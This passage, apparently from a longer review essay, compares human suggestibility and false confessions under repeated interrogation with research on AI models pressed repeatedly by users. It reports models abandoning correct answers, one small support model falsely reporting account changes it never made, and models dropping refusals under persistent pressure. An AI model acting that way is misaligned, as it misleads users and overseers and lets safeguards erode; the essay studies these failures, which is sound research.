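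The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson, a former detective, devised the best-known test of how people respond to this kind of pressure. In the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, an examiner reads out a short story, such as one about a woman robbed of her handbag on holiday, and then asks 20 questions about it. Fifteen of them are leading questions that suggest something the story didn't contain. The examiner then tells the person, however well they did, that they made a number of errors and must try to be more accurate, and asks all 20 questions again.

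"Yield" is the number of leading questions, out of 15, that the person goes along with. "Shift" is the number of answers, out of 20, that the person changes after the criticism. It counts changes in either direction, so correcting a mistake also raises the score. Hein, Scheuble and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*, compared average scores from several studies:

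| Sample | People | Yield before criticism | Yield after criticism | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public, face to face | 157 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| German students, face to face (three samples) | 277 | 3.9 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 6.3 | 2.6 to 4.4 |
| German students, online | 560 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Japanese public, online | 442 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 5.3 |

These averages give a rough estimate of the chance of yielding when asked again. The first time, the British participants accepted 31% of the misleading suggestions and resisted the rest, an average of 10.4. Yield then rose by 1.0, so at least 1.0 of those 10.4 answers changed to acceptance. No more than about 2 did, because only 2.9 answers changed in total and some must have changed in the other direction. The chance of yielding at the second asking was therefore between 10% and 19%, well below the 31% at the first. In the Japanese sample,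 the chance rose from 21% to between 29% and 37%.

Sorting could explain the British fall, since the remaining people and questions were harder to sway, but it can't explain the Japanese rise. Neither result isolates the effect of repetition, because everyone heard the criticism between the two rounds, and for many it was false. Someone who changes an answer after an examiner reports errors may be responding sensibly to bad information. A comparison group that heard the questions twice without criticism would help. The same problem arises when researchers repeatedly tell AI models that they are wrong.

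Traits predict yield better than they predict shift. Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni (2026) tested 229 Italians in *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate to … suggestibility*. Those who remembered the story poorly, described themselves as compliant or distrusted their own memories tended to yield more. These traits, together with age, sex and a few other measures, explained about 23% of the variation in yield before the criticism but only about 9% of the variation in shift. Gudjonsson and colleagues think shift depends more on the pressure of the moment.

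People who score high on suggestibility also appear more likely to confess falsely. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), the most recent scientific review paper on the subject, cites a meta-analysis in which false confessors scored higher on suggestibility than comparison groups. The difference was large in studies of real suspects (about 1.1 standard deviations) and smaller in experiments (0.33). Both kinds of study have limits, because researchers often can't be certain which real suspects were innocent and can't put people in experiments under much pressure.

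### How long false confessors held out

*False Confessions in the Post-DNA World* (Drizin and Leo, 2004) collected 125 American confessions that later evidence proved false. Drizin and Leo could establish the length of the interrogation in only 44 cases, although Kassin and colleagues give the number as 47. The average was 16.3 hours and the median was 12. Seven of the 44 lasted less than six hours, 15 lasted six to twelve, 17 lasted twelve to twenty-four, and five lasted more than a day.

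Ordinary interrogations are far shorter. Most last between half an hour and two hours, according to observational studies that Kassin and colleagues review. In a survey of 631 North American investigators, the average estimate was 1.6 hours for a typical interrogation and 4.2 hours for their longest.

Some of the gap comes from how researchers measured length and which cases they compared. Drizin and Leo sometimes relied on newspaper reports, and they warn that lawyers may count all the time in custody as questioning. In addition, 81% of their cases were murders, and police presumably question murder suspects for longer than theft suspects, even when the suspect is guilty. The result therefore depends heavily on the comparison. If 5% of comparable interrogations last more than six hours, Drizin and Leo's figures imply that a long one is about a hundred times as likely as a short one to produce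 a false confession. If half of all murder interrogations last that long, it is only about five times as likely.

The length of an interrogation also depends partly on how long the suspect resists, because questioning usually ends soon after a confession. An innocent person who confesses after 14 hours adds a 14-hour case to the data, whether the last hour was harder to bear than the first or was just another chance to give in.

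These records can't give the overall rate of false confessions either. Garrett (2020), a law professor, writes that 40 of the first 250 people exonerated by DNA evidence in the United States had falsely confessed. That 16% is a share of wrongly convicted people, not of everyone who confesses.

### What else happens in the interrogation room

Long interrogations usually combine repeated questions with other kinds of pressure. American police may lie about the evidence. They may also use minimisation, offering sympathy and moral excuses that make the crime seem less serious and imply leniency without promising it. The suspect is alone and may not have slept.

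Marty Tankleff, who was 17, found his parents lying in pools of blood and called for help. Police spent several hours accusing him of the attack, and he kept denying it. The lead detective then told him, falsely, that his father had woken up in hospital and named him as the attacker, and Tankleff confessed. He was exonerated 18 years later. The hours of pressure may have made him more likely to confess, but they had not been enough by themselves.

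Experiments have isolated several of these factors. In 1996, Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key, which none of them had done. After the students denied it, the experimenter asked them to sign a confession. Without a witness, 48% signed, compared with 94% when a supposed witness said she had seen them press the key.

An accusation and a request alone were enough to get 48% of the students to sign. But the students had much less to lose than a murder suspect, so the figure is weak evidence of how many suspects would sign.

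A 2023 meta-analysis by Catlin and colleagues, cited by Kassin and colleagues, found that false evidence multiplied the odds of a false confession by 2.88 compared with direct questioning, and minimisation multiplied them by 2.61. If 10% of innocent people confessed under direct questioning, about 24% would confess when shown false evidence and about 22% under minimisation.

In 2016, Frenda and colleagues tested the effect of sleep loss on its own by randomly assigning people to stay awake all night or to sleep. Those who stayed awake were more likely to sign a false confession in the morning. The evidence on isolation is less direct. In one experiment, people under physical stress had a larger rise in blood pressure when they were alone than when they had a supportive companion, but the experiment did not test confessions.

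Kassin and colleagues cite experiments on prolonged custody, but none of them varied only the number of times an interrogator asked. There is still good reason to expect repetition to work. Gudjonsson found that some false confessors had wanted to sleep, make a phone call or go home. If confessing seems to be the only way to end the questioning, a suspect who expects more questions has a reason to confess, much as an employee who keeps getting login prompts has a reason to approve one. About 30 American states now require police to record interrogations for some or all crimes. Researchers could use those recordings to count denials and calculate the chance that a suspect yields after each one, at least in cases where later evidence settled who was guilty.

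### The case for persistent questioning

Guilty people often deny a crime at first, and an officer who accepted every denial would lose many true confessions. One principle of police interviewing in England and Wales is that questioning "is not unfair merely because it is persistent". Officers there may keep questioning a suspect who has chosen to stay silent. But by law they must record interviews and allow detained suspects eight continuous hours of rest in every 24.

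Reid, the company behind the most influential American interrogation method, disputes that length proves coercion. In *Does an interrogation that exceeds 6 hours mean that the resulting confession was coerced?* (2011), Reid points out that the median interrogation in Drizin and Leo's cases lasted 12 hours, so their data don't support a cutoff at six. The median is irrelevant, since every case in the sample was a false confession. But Reid is right that such a sample can't show how many long interrogations end in true confessions. In another piece, *New York Times article of false confessions*, Reid accepts that excessively long interrogations make false confessions more likely, and advises investigators to reconsider a suspect's status after four hours without progress.

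Arithmetic supports that advice even if suspects don't become more likely to confess as questioning goes on. Suppose police question 900 guilty and 100 innocent suspects, and each hour 30% of the remaining guilty suspects and 5% of the remaining innocent ones confess. In the first hour, 270 confessions are true and 5 are false, so about 2% are false. By the seventh hour, most of the guilty suspects have already confessed, and about 10% of new confessions are false. By the thirteenth hour, about 42% are. (These numbers are invented, but guilty participants did confess more often than innocent ones in an experiment by Russano and colleagues.) Persistence may therefore produce mostly true confessions overall and still be a poor way to question the people who have held out longest.

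Other critics doubt the research itself. Cassell (1999) questioned whether the people in an earlier collection of cases by Leo and Richard Ofshe were really innocent. This objection applies less to the 2004 collection, which includes only confessions that evidence had proved false. The Forensic Panel's *Study of False Confession Research Reveals Critical Gaps That Mislead Courts* (2025) argues that experiments don't reproduce the interrogation of a suspect in a major crime. That is a good reason to distrust the experiments' exact percentages, but not to dismiss confessions like Tankleff's.

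### Edwards and the ban on renewed questioning

Since *Miranda v. Arizona* in 1966, American police have had to warn suspects in custody that they may remain silent and have a lawyer present. A suspect can waive these rights. In *Edwards v. Arizona* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether police could ask for a waiver again after a suspect had requested a lawyer.

Police arrested Robert Edwards in January 1976 on charges of robbery, burglary and murder. He answered questions at first, then said he wanted a lawyer before making a deal, and the officers stopped questioning him. Two other detectives came to the jail the next morning. Edwards told a guard he didn't want to talk to anyone, but the guard said he had to. The detectives read him his rights again and played him a recording of another suspect implicating him, and he confessed.

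Arizona's courts had found the confession voluntary, but the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could not use it. A suspect who has asked for a lawyer does not give up that right just by answering when police start questioning him again. The police may not question him again until he has a lawyer, unless he reopens the conversation himself. Later decisions applied the rule to questions about a different crime, to officers from a different agency, and to suspects who had already spoken to a lawyer but didn't have one in the room.

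The case is weak evidence that persistence wears people down. Edwards gave in after one night, and the guard's order or the recording may have mattered more than the second request. But under the rule, judges don't have to decide what made him talk, only whether he asked for a lawyer and the police came back to question him anyway.

### Shatzer and the fourteen days

In 2003, Michael Shatzer was in a Maryland prison for another offence when a detective came to ask about the alleged sexual abuse of his son. Shatzer refused to talk without a lawyer, and the detective left. A different detective came in 2006, after the boy had given more details. This time Shatzer waived his rights and made incriminating statements. In *Maryland v. Shatzer* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the statements and held that the protection from *Edwards* ends once a suspect has been out of custody for 14 days.

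Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion says *Edwards* is meant to prevent police from "badgering" a suspect into giving up a right he has already claimed. It attributes the danger to both the officers' persistence and the mounting pressure of custody. A suspect who has gone home is no longer isolated, has probably been able to get advice, and knows that asking for a lawyer stopped the questioning last time. A new request should therefore wear him down no more than the first one did. Extending the ban indefinitely would also prevent police from obtaining some voluntary confessions, which the Court considers an "unmitigated good".

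The Court counted Shatzer's return to the general prison population as a break in custody because he went back to his normal routine and the detective had no power over the length of his sentence.

All nine justices agreed that his statements were admissible, but two objected to the 14-day rule. Justice Clarence Thomas asked why the protection should last 14 days after release rather than 0, 10 or 100, and would not have extended it beyond custody. Justice John Paul Stevens thought 14 days could be too short. Police promise a lawyer to a suspect who can't afford one. If they come back two weeks later without a lawyer, he may conclude that the promise was a lie and that refusing again is pointless. Stevens added that prisoners remain under the state's control and can't easily get advice, so police could return to them again and again.

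Scalia expects a suspect to learn from his first refusal that refusing works, because the officer left, while Stevens expects him to learn that it doesn't, because the officer came back and there is still no lawyer. Neither cites data on how suspects behave after two weeks at home. In Dolinski's experiment the effect of a refusal faded within days, which gives Scalia some support, but the experiment took place in a student dormitory, which is a poor model of a police station.

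Scalia's argument also addresses only attrition. Suppose each new request is no more coercive than the first and has a 2% chance of success. Police who returned to a prisoner every two weeks would make 26 requests in a year and have about a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. The majority would presumably see a success as the prisoner freely changing his mind, as long as no single request was coercive. For a company guarding its passwords, the same persistence would mean a 41% chance of losing one.

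### Ending the questions or relying on refusal

A right to refuse protects suspects only if they can keep refusing. Each new request makes them say no to someone face to face again, which is socially uncomfortable. *Edwards* aims to stop police from asking again, so its protection doesn't depend on how stubborn the suspect is or how repeated requests affect the chance of yielding. Courts also exclude confessions obtained by breaking the rule, which leaves police with less to gain from breaking it.

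The suspect still has to ask for a lawyer first, and most don't. About 80% of American suspects waive their rights, according to studies that Kassin and colleagues cite. Innocent people may be especially likely to waive them. In an experiment with a mock crime, 81% of innocent participants signed a waiver, compared with 36% of guilty ones, and many of the innocent said they had nothing to hide. Kassin and colleagues therefore recommend that young and vulnerable suspects have a lawyer present during interrogation, whether or not they ask for one.

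## AI models that are told again and again that they are wrong

Researchers test AI models much as Gudjonsson tested people's suggestibility. They ask a question, tell the model its answer is wrong, and record whether the answer changes. AI models are easier to study than suspects or help-desk agents because researchers can replay a conversation hundreds of times with one sentence changed and keep a transcript of every refusal.

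In these tests, the model usually has to stick to a correct answer, and sometimes to a trained limit, such as staying neutral on abortion. It should give up either one only for a good reason. Giving in without a good reason is sycophancy, which means siding with the user at the expense of what is correct.

### Why training on approval encourages agreement

Companies train chat models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two replies and pick the better one, and a second AI model learns to predict their picks. The company then trains the chat model to write replies that the second model scores highly. If raters even slightly prefer replies that agree with them, the second model gives those replies higher scores, and the chat model learns to agree more.

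The standard reference is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2023). According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters preferred sycophantic replies to correct ones a significant share of the time. In a well-known case in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had endorsed obviously false claims. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) attributes this behavior to training that pushed too hard for agreement.

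The causal link is less certain than this history suggests. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that the earlier evidence is mostly observational. Some kinds of sycophancy grow during this training, but it is often unclear whether the cause is the raters' preferences, the training algorithm or both.

### Separating pressure from evidence

A model that changes its answer may be doing the right thing, since users are sometimes right. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, therefore define sycophancy by two conditions. Write Q for the question, C for the evidence in front of the model, C′ for evidence that supports the opposite answer, P for the user's pressure, and π for the model's probabilities of giving each possible answer. A model that isn't sycophantic satisfies both:

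Pressure independence: π(answer | P, C, Q) = π(answer | no pressure, C, Q)

Evidence responsiveness: π(answer | P, C, Q) ≠ π(answer | P, C′, Q)

Pressure alone should not change a model's answers, but reversing the evidence should. For example, an explanation of how the body processes a drug is evidence, while a user who only claims to be a doctor and expects agreement is applying pressure.

This definition counts a model that ignores everyone and everything as sycophantic, which is broader than the word's usual meaning. But the second condition is useful, because without it a developer could solve the problem by building a model that never changes its answer. The first condition may be too strict, since a real doctor's statement about a drug is some evidence. Mohsin and colleagues call the definition a working framework, and it seems about right for anonymous claims typed into a chat window.

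### Three pushes from a fixed script

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) collected 103,939 graded replies. They put 200 questions to eight models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, then tested two of them again with reasoning at maximum. The user first asked each question by itself, then pushed three times for a particular answer. If the question had a correct answer, the user pushed for a wrong one.

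The three pushes had fixed wording and grew more direct. In the plain repetition condition, the user sent only those pushes. In the other 12 conditions, the user began each push with either a logical fallacy, such as claimed expertise, or a statement of mood, such as "I feel hopeless about this." Every question went through all 13 conditions. The table gives the share of conversations that ended with the model endorsing the user's answer, excluding those where it had already done so before the first push.

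| What the user added | Ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Everyone else agrees | 17.4% |
| Three months already spent acting on the claim | 16.5% |
| Twenty years of expertise | 15.9% |
| Nothing (plain repetition) | 15.0% |
| Hopelessness at every push | 14.9% |
| The claim must be true or everything falls apart | 9.2% |
| Either agree or you don't care about helping | 9.1% |
| All four emotional framings together | 13.2% |
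| All eight fallacies together | 12.9% |

When Yang and colleagues compared conditions within the same model and question, emotional framing lowered agreement by 3.2 percentage points and fallacies by 3.6. The user pushed three times in every condition, so these results show that adding emotional framing or fallacies didn't help, not that repetition beat the other tactics.

A one-line statement of mood is also very different from pleading. The last two fallacies are closer to it, since one is a guilt appeal and the other describes a life about to collapse, and they were the least effective. That fits O'Keefe's finding that heavy-handed guilt appeals persuade people less. But both sentences also contain an obviously bad argument, which may be why they failed.

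Whether models gave in depended far more on the kind of question than on the tactic. They gave up plain facts, such as the capital of France, in 1.3% of conversations. When asked about something nobody has measured, they asserted an invented value in 8.0%. They endorsed one side of a contested policy in 13.1%, and sided with the user on personal choices, such as whether to wind down with a warm bath or a slow walk, in 77.0%. A statistical model of the results scored 0.523 on a measure of fit, where 0 is no better than using the overall average. Removing the kind of question lowered that score by 0.485, removing the AI model lowered it by 0.139, and removing the tactic lowered it by 0.009.

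The 15% figure is therefore not alarming by itself. About 1,300 of the 2,453 conversations that ended in agreement were about personal choices, and telling someone to go ahead and have a bath breaks no safeguard. Conversations about contested policies are a better test, because models are trained to keep a limit there. Grok-4.3 endorsed the user's position in 0.4% of these conversations, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 51.4%.

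### Up to 24 pushes from a user who adapts

A month earlier, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had reported much higher rates and a strong link with emotion. In their benchmark, an AI model plays a user who sincerely believes something false. It reads each reply, picks one of 24 tactics and writes a one-sentence challenge, for up to 25 turns including the opening question. Each challenge must make a new argument, so the benchmark tests persistence but not plain repetition.

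One hundred questions each contain a false assumption, for instance that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. Another 100 rest on a stereotype. An AI judge scores every reply from 4 (firmly rejects the false claim) to 0 (collapse, where the model states the claim as its own view, without conditions). A person independently labelled 100 of the replies and agreed with the judge on 88.

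Collapse became more common as the conversations went on. On the false assumptions, the four commercial models had collapsed on 25% to 51% of questions by turn 5 and on 65% to 97% by turn 25. They did better on the stereotypes, where GPT-5.6 Terra went from 0% to 20%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the models did better there because companies train them not to endorse stereotypes, but have no comparable training for holding on to a fact when a user keeps objecting. That is plausible, although the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

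The models weakened their positions on 44.3% of the turns in which the simulated user made an emotional appeal, compared with 20.0% for logical fallacies and 21.6% for plain disagreement. Pity, where the user says that the exchange makes them feel stupid or dismissed, was the most effective tactic, with rates of 80.3% on the false assumptions and 64.4% on the stereotypes. Anger came second. Fear, however, did slightly worse than plain disagreement on the stereotypes.

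### Why the two studies disagree about emotion

Yang and colleagues assigned the tactics, so a difference between two conditions must come from the added sentence or from chance. In SPINE, the simulated user chose its tactic after reading the model's latest reply. It may have turned to pity when the model had just apologised or begun to hedge, and the next reply might then have been weaker regardless of what the user wrote. The bias could also run the other way, because a position already at 1 has little room to fall. The 44.3% is therefore an association and doesn't establish the effect of an emotional appeal.

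The two studies also measured different things. Tang and colleagues count any fall in the score, including a fall from 4 to 3, and a reply can score 3 while clearly sticking to the correct facts. When a user says they feel stupid, a gentler reply may lose a point without conceding anything. Of the 4,124 falls in the analysis of tactics, only about 680 were collapses. The published breakdown doesn't show which tactics produced them.

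The number of pushes explains less of the difference between the two studies than one might expect. After four pushes, the commercial models in SPINE had already given in on at least a quarter of the false assumptions, while the models in the other study gave up plain facts in 1.3% of conversations after three. The different questions and the adaptive user must account for much of that gap. It's still possible that a plea works only after a long argument, which three pushes can't test.

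The scripted design is clearly better for testing whether emotional framing makes models yield, though it covers only brief statements of mood. SPINE also has a useful experiment on a different question, in which Tang and colleagues changed the simulated user but kept the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the same 100 false assumptions.

| Simulated user | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 |
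|---|---|---|
| Full version | 50% | 92% |
| Played by a weaker AI model | 46% | 75% |
| Limited to four tactics, none emotional | 33% | 81% |
| Fixed script | 20% | script ended at turn 5 |

A user who responds to what the model says is evidently much more effective than one who reads from a script. The user with no emotional tactics could only express confusion, restate the claim, cite experience or disagree, yet succeeded 81% of the time. Emotional appeals may explain some of the 11-point gap between this user and the one with the full menu, but the full menu also had more logical and credibility tactics. Choosing the tactic at random on each turn of an adaptive conversation would settle the question and require only a small change to the benchmark.

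### How the chance of yielding changes

SPINE's totals can be used to calculate how often a model that has held out so far yields in the next five turns. GPT-5.6 Terra had collapsed on 25, 45, 53, 58 and 65 of the 100 false assumptions after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 turns. It therefore collapsed in 25% of conversations in the first five turns and in 27% of the remaining ones (20 of 75) in the next five. The rates for the last three blocks of five turns were 15% (8 of 55), 11% (5 of 47) and 17% (7 of 42).

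| Model | Turns 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 34% | 21% | 7% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 52% | 38% | 33% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 86% | 43% | 25% | 0% |

A user who keeps pressing Terra for 25 turns succeeds far more often than one who stops after five. But there is no clear attrition, because the chance of success doesn't steadily rise from one block of turns to the next. The rise at the end, from five collapses in 47 to seven in 42, could easily be luck. Some attrition could still be hidden, since the false claims that are hardest to refute probably drop out first, leaving easier ones for the later blocks.

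The first block contains only four pushes, and Terra got two of the questions wrong before the user had objected to anything. Excluding those two questions, the chance per push is about 6.5% in the first block, 6.0% in the second, and between 2% and 4% after that.

Gemini is the exception, because after the same correction its chance of collapsing at each push roughly doubles, from 15% in the first block to 32% in the second. Sorting can't produce a rise, so something about those conversations made later pushes more effective. The cause may have been attrition, or the simulated user, which had to find a new argument each time and could use the replies to identify which ones were working, or both. Only seven conversations remained after turn 10, too few to support a conclusion.

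When Yang and colleagues used scripted pushes, the chance of a model giving in fell much more steeply from one push to the next. Among the conversations that ended in agreement, one push was enough in 84.0%, while 9.3% took two pushes and 6.6% took all three. Across all eligible conversations, the chance of a model giving in was about 11% at the first push, 1.4% at the second and 1% at the third. These figures leave out models that gave in and later took it back. Much of the fall occurs because the questions range from the capital of France to baths and walks. Models that are going to endorse a bath usually do so at once, so the later pushes are mostly made in conversations where the model is harder to sway.

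Two other studies find that models yield more later in a conversation. In *FIGS* (2026), which uses conversations with five user messages, only 6% of the sycophantic failures that the judge cited were in the model's first reply, and 31% to 33% were in the fifth. But the users flatter the model and reveal more about themselves as they go, which gives it more to be sycophantic about in later replies. The judge also tends to quote the clearest instance of a failure, which may come after the first one. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that, in three small, older models, stating a wrong opinion over several rounds changed more answers than stating it once. That supports a cumulative effect of persistence, but does not necessarily mean that the chance of yielding rises with each round.

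A developer could end conversations sooner. Stopping at turn 10 would have cut Terra's collapses from 65 to 45, but a user can open a new conversation with a model that remembers nothing of the last one. If the outcomes were independent, a user who tried two ten-turn conversations would succeed at least once about 70% of the time, slightly more often than in a single conversation of 25 turns. The outcomes probably aren't independent, because a claim that is hard to refute in one conversation is hard to refute in the next.

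### Following the user or abandoning a known answer

A model that sides with a mistaken user may never have had a reliable answer of its own. Yang and colleagues used logic puzzles to separate these cases from those where a model gives up an answer it can reliably reach. They counted a puzzle as solvable for a model if its first answer, before any pressure, was right in at least 80% of the other conditions, and as unsolvable if it was right in at most 20%. On the hard puzzles, models gave in in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could solve (11 of 310) and 35.5% of those about puzzles they couldn't (114 of 321). Most apparent caving on hard problems is therefore deference to a user who sounds sure when the model doesn't.

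Answering correctly at first does little to stop a model from giving in. When a model happened to answer correctly on a puzzle it usually got wrong, it gave in 38.6% of the time, about as often as when it had been wrong from the start (34.7%). Being able to check the claim does protect it. The researchers calculated the smallest number of clues needed to prove each wrong answer impossible, and wrote easy and hard questions about the same puzzles. Models adopted the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough to rule it out, and in 48.0% when it took 12 or 16 clues.

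More reasoning should then help, and on these problems it did. With reasoning at maximum, Claude-Sonnet-5 solved all of the hard puzzles on the first attempt, up from 69.9%, and GPT-5.6-Luna solved 98.1%, up from 24.4%. Neither model adopted a wrong answer in any of the 1,196 conversations about puzzles and equations. On personal choices, reasoning reduced how often Claude-Sonnet-5 sided with the user from 44.2% to 25.2%, but GPT-5.6-Luna did so about 90% of the time either way.

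*Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that when a model can't finish its reasoning, caving and genuine self-correction behave like one general tendency to change the answer. When models have enough room to finish, the two behave differently, and models correct more errors than they introduce after a user objects.

But reasoning doesn't help in every case. Some of the commercial models in SPINE also used reasoning, and they still gave in on most of the false assumptions. A version of the small open model Olmo trained to reason gave in on 88% of them, compared with 90% for the version without that training. A model can refute a wrong answer to a puzzle from the puzzle alone, but it can't deduce how traffic lights detect cars, and a confident user can always say that the textbooks are mistaken.

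### What the reasoning says when the answer gives way

Some models write out their reasoning, called a trace, before they reply. Tang and colleagues had another AI model read the traces from the point where the models gave in. The traces still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro explained correctly that the sensors detect metal, and held that position until turn 12. In its trace, it then described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but its reply contained none.

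*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that the most common failure among models that reason well follows the same pattern. Their reasoning stays correct through eight turns of pressure, but their final answer changes. If this is typical, persistence can make a model abandon a right answer that it still has available, and giving it more facts won't help.

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) find almost the opposite in *Talked Out of the Truth*. They tested five models on questions about images, such as clock faces and pathology slides. The reasoning nearly always went wrong along with the answer. Sycophancy rates in the reasoning and the answers differed by only 1.4 percentage points on average, and by less when the pressure came after a first answer.

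This disagreement comes partly from the definitions. When a model states the correct fact in its reasoning trace and then looks for a way to accommodate the user, Tang and colleagues count the correct position as present, but Islam and colleagues count the reasoning as sycophantic. The tasks also differ, and a model can more easily reason its way to a new interpretation of a blurred slide than to a wrong account of how a traffic light works.

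Islam and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning causes the answer. They took cases where the model had given in to every kind of pressure, replaced the reasoning with the model's own earlier, correct reasoning, and left the user's claim in place. On maths problems this restored 79.2% of the answers, so the reasoning did affect them. On pathology slides it restored only 31.4%. How well a model's written reasoning explains its answer therefore varies by task, and I would be cautious about concluding from it that a model "knew better" and decided to please the user.

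### A bare claim can do better than authority

Islam and colleagues tried five ways of giving the model a wrong answer. The plainest, "The answer is X," was the most effective. When it came with the question, the model gave the wrong answer in 57.9% of cases, compared with 45.1% when the user claimed to be an expert and 24% when the user was "absolutely convinced." The order of the top two stayed the same when the researchers reworded the sentences and when the claim came after the model had already answered.

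One explanation is that a sentence with no speaker reads like part of the question or an answer key, while "as an expert" marks the claim as somebody's opinion. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested this more directly on six small open models. After a model answered correctly, they inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer and varied who seemed to be speaking.

| Inserted text | Correct answers that turned wrong |
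|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Wrong answer, labelled as coming from people | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Most of the effect remains when the claim isn't attributed to anyone. It nearly disappears, falling to 15.2%, if the asserted answer isn't one of the available options, so the model needs an available answer to switch to. Attributing the claim to an expert panel raised the rate by about 13 points, but claimed expertise lowered it by about 13 points in the study by Islam and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues found hardly any difference. The safest reading is that the claim itself produces most of the effect and authority changes it inconsistently. The office-key experiment by Bullee and colleagues gave a similar result with people.

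The effect of expressed certainty is just as inconsistent. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that models generally agreed more as the user sounded more certain. Its questions were about debates, moral judgements and preferences, so there was no correct answer to keep the models from agreeing.

The table also distinguishes between asking a model to check its answer again and giving it a claim to agree with. Asking it to check again has little effect. Jittham found the same with six older models that had to judge whether hotel reviews were fake. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of the judgements, while telling the model that the opposite was true changed 15% to 34%. His figures need some caution, because they are inconsistent. On average, 19.4% of judgements went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, but the reported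 drop is 6.3.

### A support agent with a verification rule

Most of these tests measure whether a model will say something false. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) also tested a situation much closer to the Clorox help desk. An AI customer-support agent could change an account only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Simulated users without that confirmation pressed for changes by claiming authority, citing sources, saying others agreed, or repeating the demand.

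Five of the seven models never broke the rule, including some that readily gave up correct answers to questions. The other two were small models. Ministral 3B broke the rule mainly when the user claimed authority, and Ministral 8B reported making changes that it hadn't made. So how often a model gives up facts is a poor guide to whether it will keep a rule. The explanation may be the same as for the puzzles, because the agent could check the user's claim against the system message in one step. A human clerk who has to judge whether a voice sounds genuine has a harder task.

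Basta and colleagues also challenged the models' answers to factual questions, both when the user was right and when the user was wrong. From the two rates of giving way, they calculated a measure of discrimination used in signal detection theory:

d′ = z(rate when the user is right) − z(rate when the user is wrong)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose a model gives way to 80% of correct challenges and 20% of mistaken ones, which makes d′ about 1.7. A new instruction then reduces the rates to 60% and 8%. The model gives way to far fewer mistaken users, but d′ is still about 1.7. It has become more stubborn without getting better at telling who is right. (The numbers are invented.)

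By this measure, only the GPT-6 models discriminated well. Citing a source made five of the seven models more likely to give way and four of them worse at discriminating. Stronger wording had little additional effect. A citation looks like evidence, but these models couldn't check the source.

### Remedies that backfire or cost too much

Bhalla and Gligorić tested whether telling six models not to be sycophantic would help, using debate questions that came with a hint of the user's view. The instruction moderately reduced sycophancy in some models, but it helped least when the user sounded most certain, and it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. It made other models more likely to contradict the user, which is also a failure because the user's opinion still affects the answer.

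More specific instructions also have drawbacks. Basta and colleagues told models to change an answer only if rechecking or checkable evidence supported the change. This mostly changed how readily the models gave way overall, and made only one model better at telling when to change its answer. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), an instruction against sycophancy reduced errors that matched the user's belief by up to 6.5 percentage points in some settings. But with reasoning off, it also turned about a fifth of the correct answers from DeepSeek and Doubao into expressions of uncertainty.

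Changing the model itself involves a similar trade-off. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) finds that methods which make models less likely to give in without good evidence often make them worse at accepting real evidence. The two behaviours rely on overlapping parts of the network, so weakening one tends to weaken the other, although the overlap varies between models and tasks.

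Bhalla and Gligorić had more success when they showed models ten worked examples in which the model identifies what the user is suggesting, considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and then decides. This brought the effect of the user's hint close to zero in most models. Claude Sonnet was the only model they tested with added evidence, and it still responded to that evidence. Claude Haiku, which already tended to contradict users, did so even more.

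Mohsin and colleagues trained five models to meet their two conditions, with separate rewards for resisting pressure and for following the evidence. Sycophancy fell in all five. It also fell by up to 17 points on a separate test in which the prompt hints at a wrong answer, a kind of pressure that the training did not include.

Users can also help themselves by asking a question without attaching an answer and by breaking a hard problem into steps that the model can check, as Yang and colleagues advise. This helps someone who wants the truth, but it doesn't stop a user who wants the model to give way. Where the safeguard protects an account, the software that changes the account can itself require the verification result, so that a model that has been persuaded to give way still can't make the change.

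## AI models that are asked again after refusing

SPINE and most other tests of sycophancy measure whether a model gives up a belief. A model can drop a refusal without changing its mind about any fact. It can also take back a concession about a belief later in the conversation. In one set of conversations by Yang and colleagues, in which the user's mood shifted, GPT-5.6-Luna took back 56.5% of its early concessions by the last push. But no model can take back instructions that a user has already read, or money it has already sent. Since the requester needs only one success, a useful measure is the chance of at least one success in a given number of attempts.

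### Success by number of attempts

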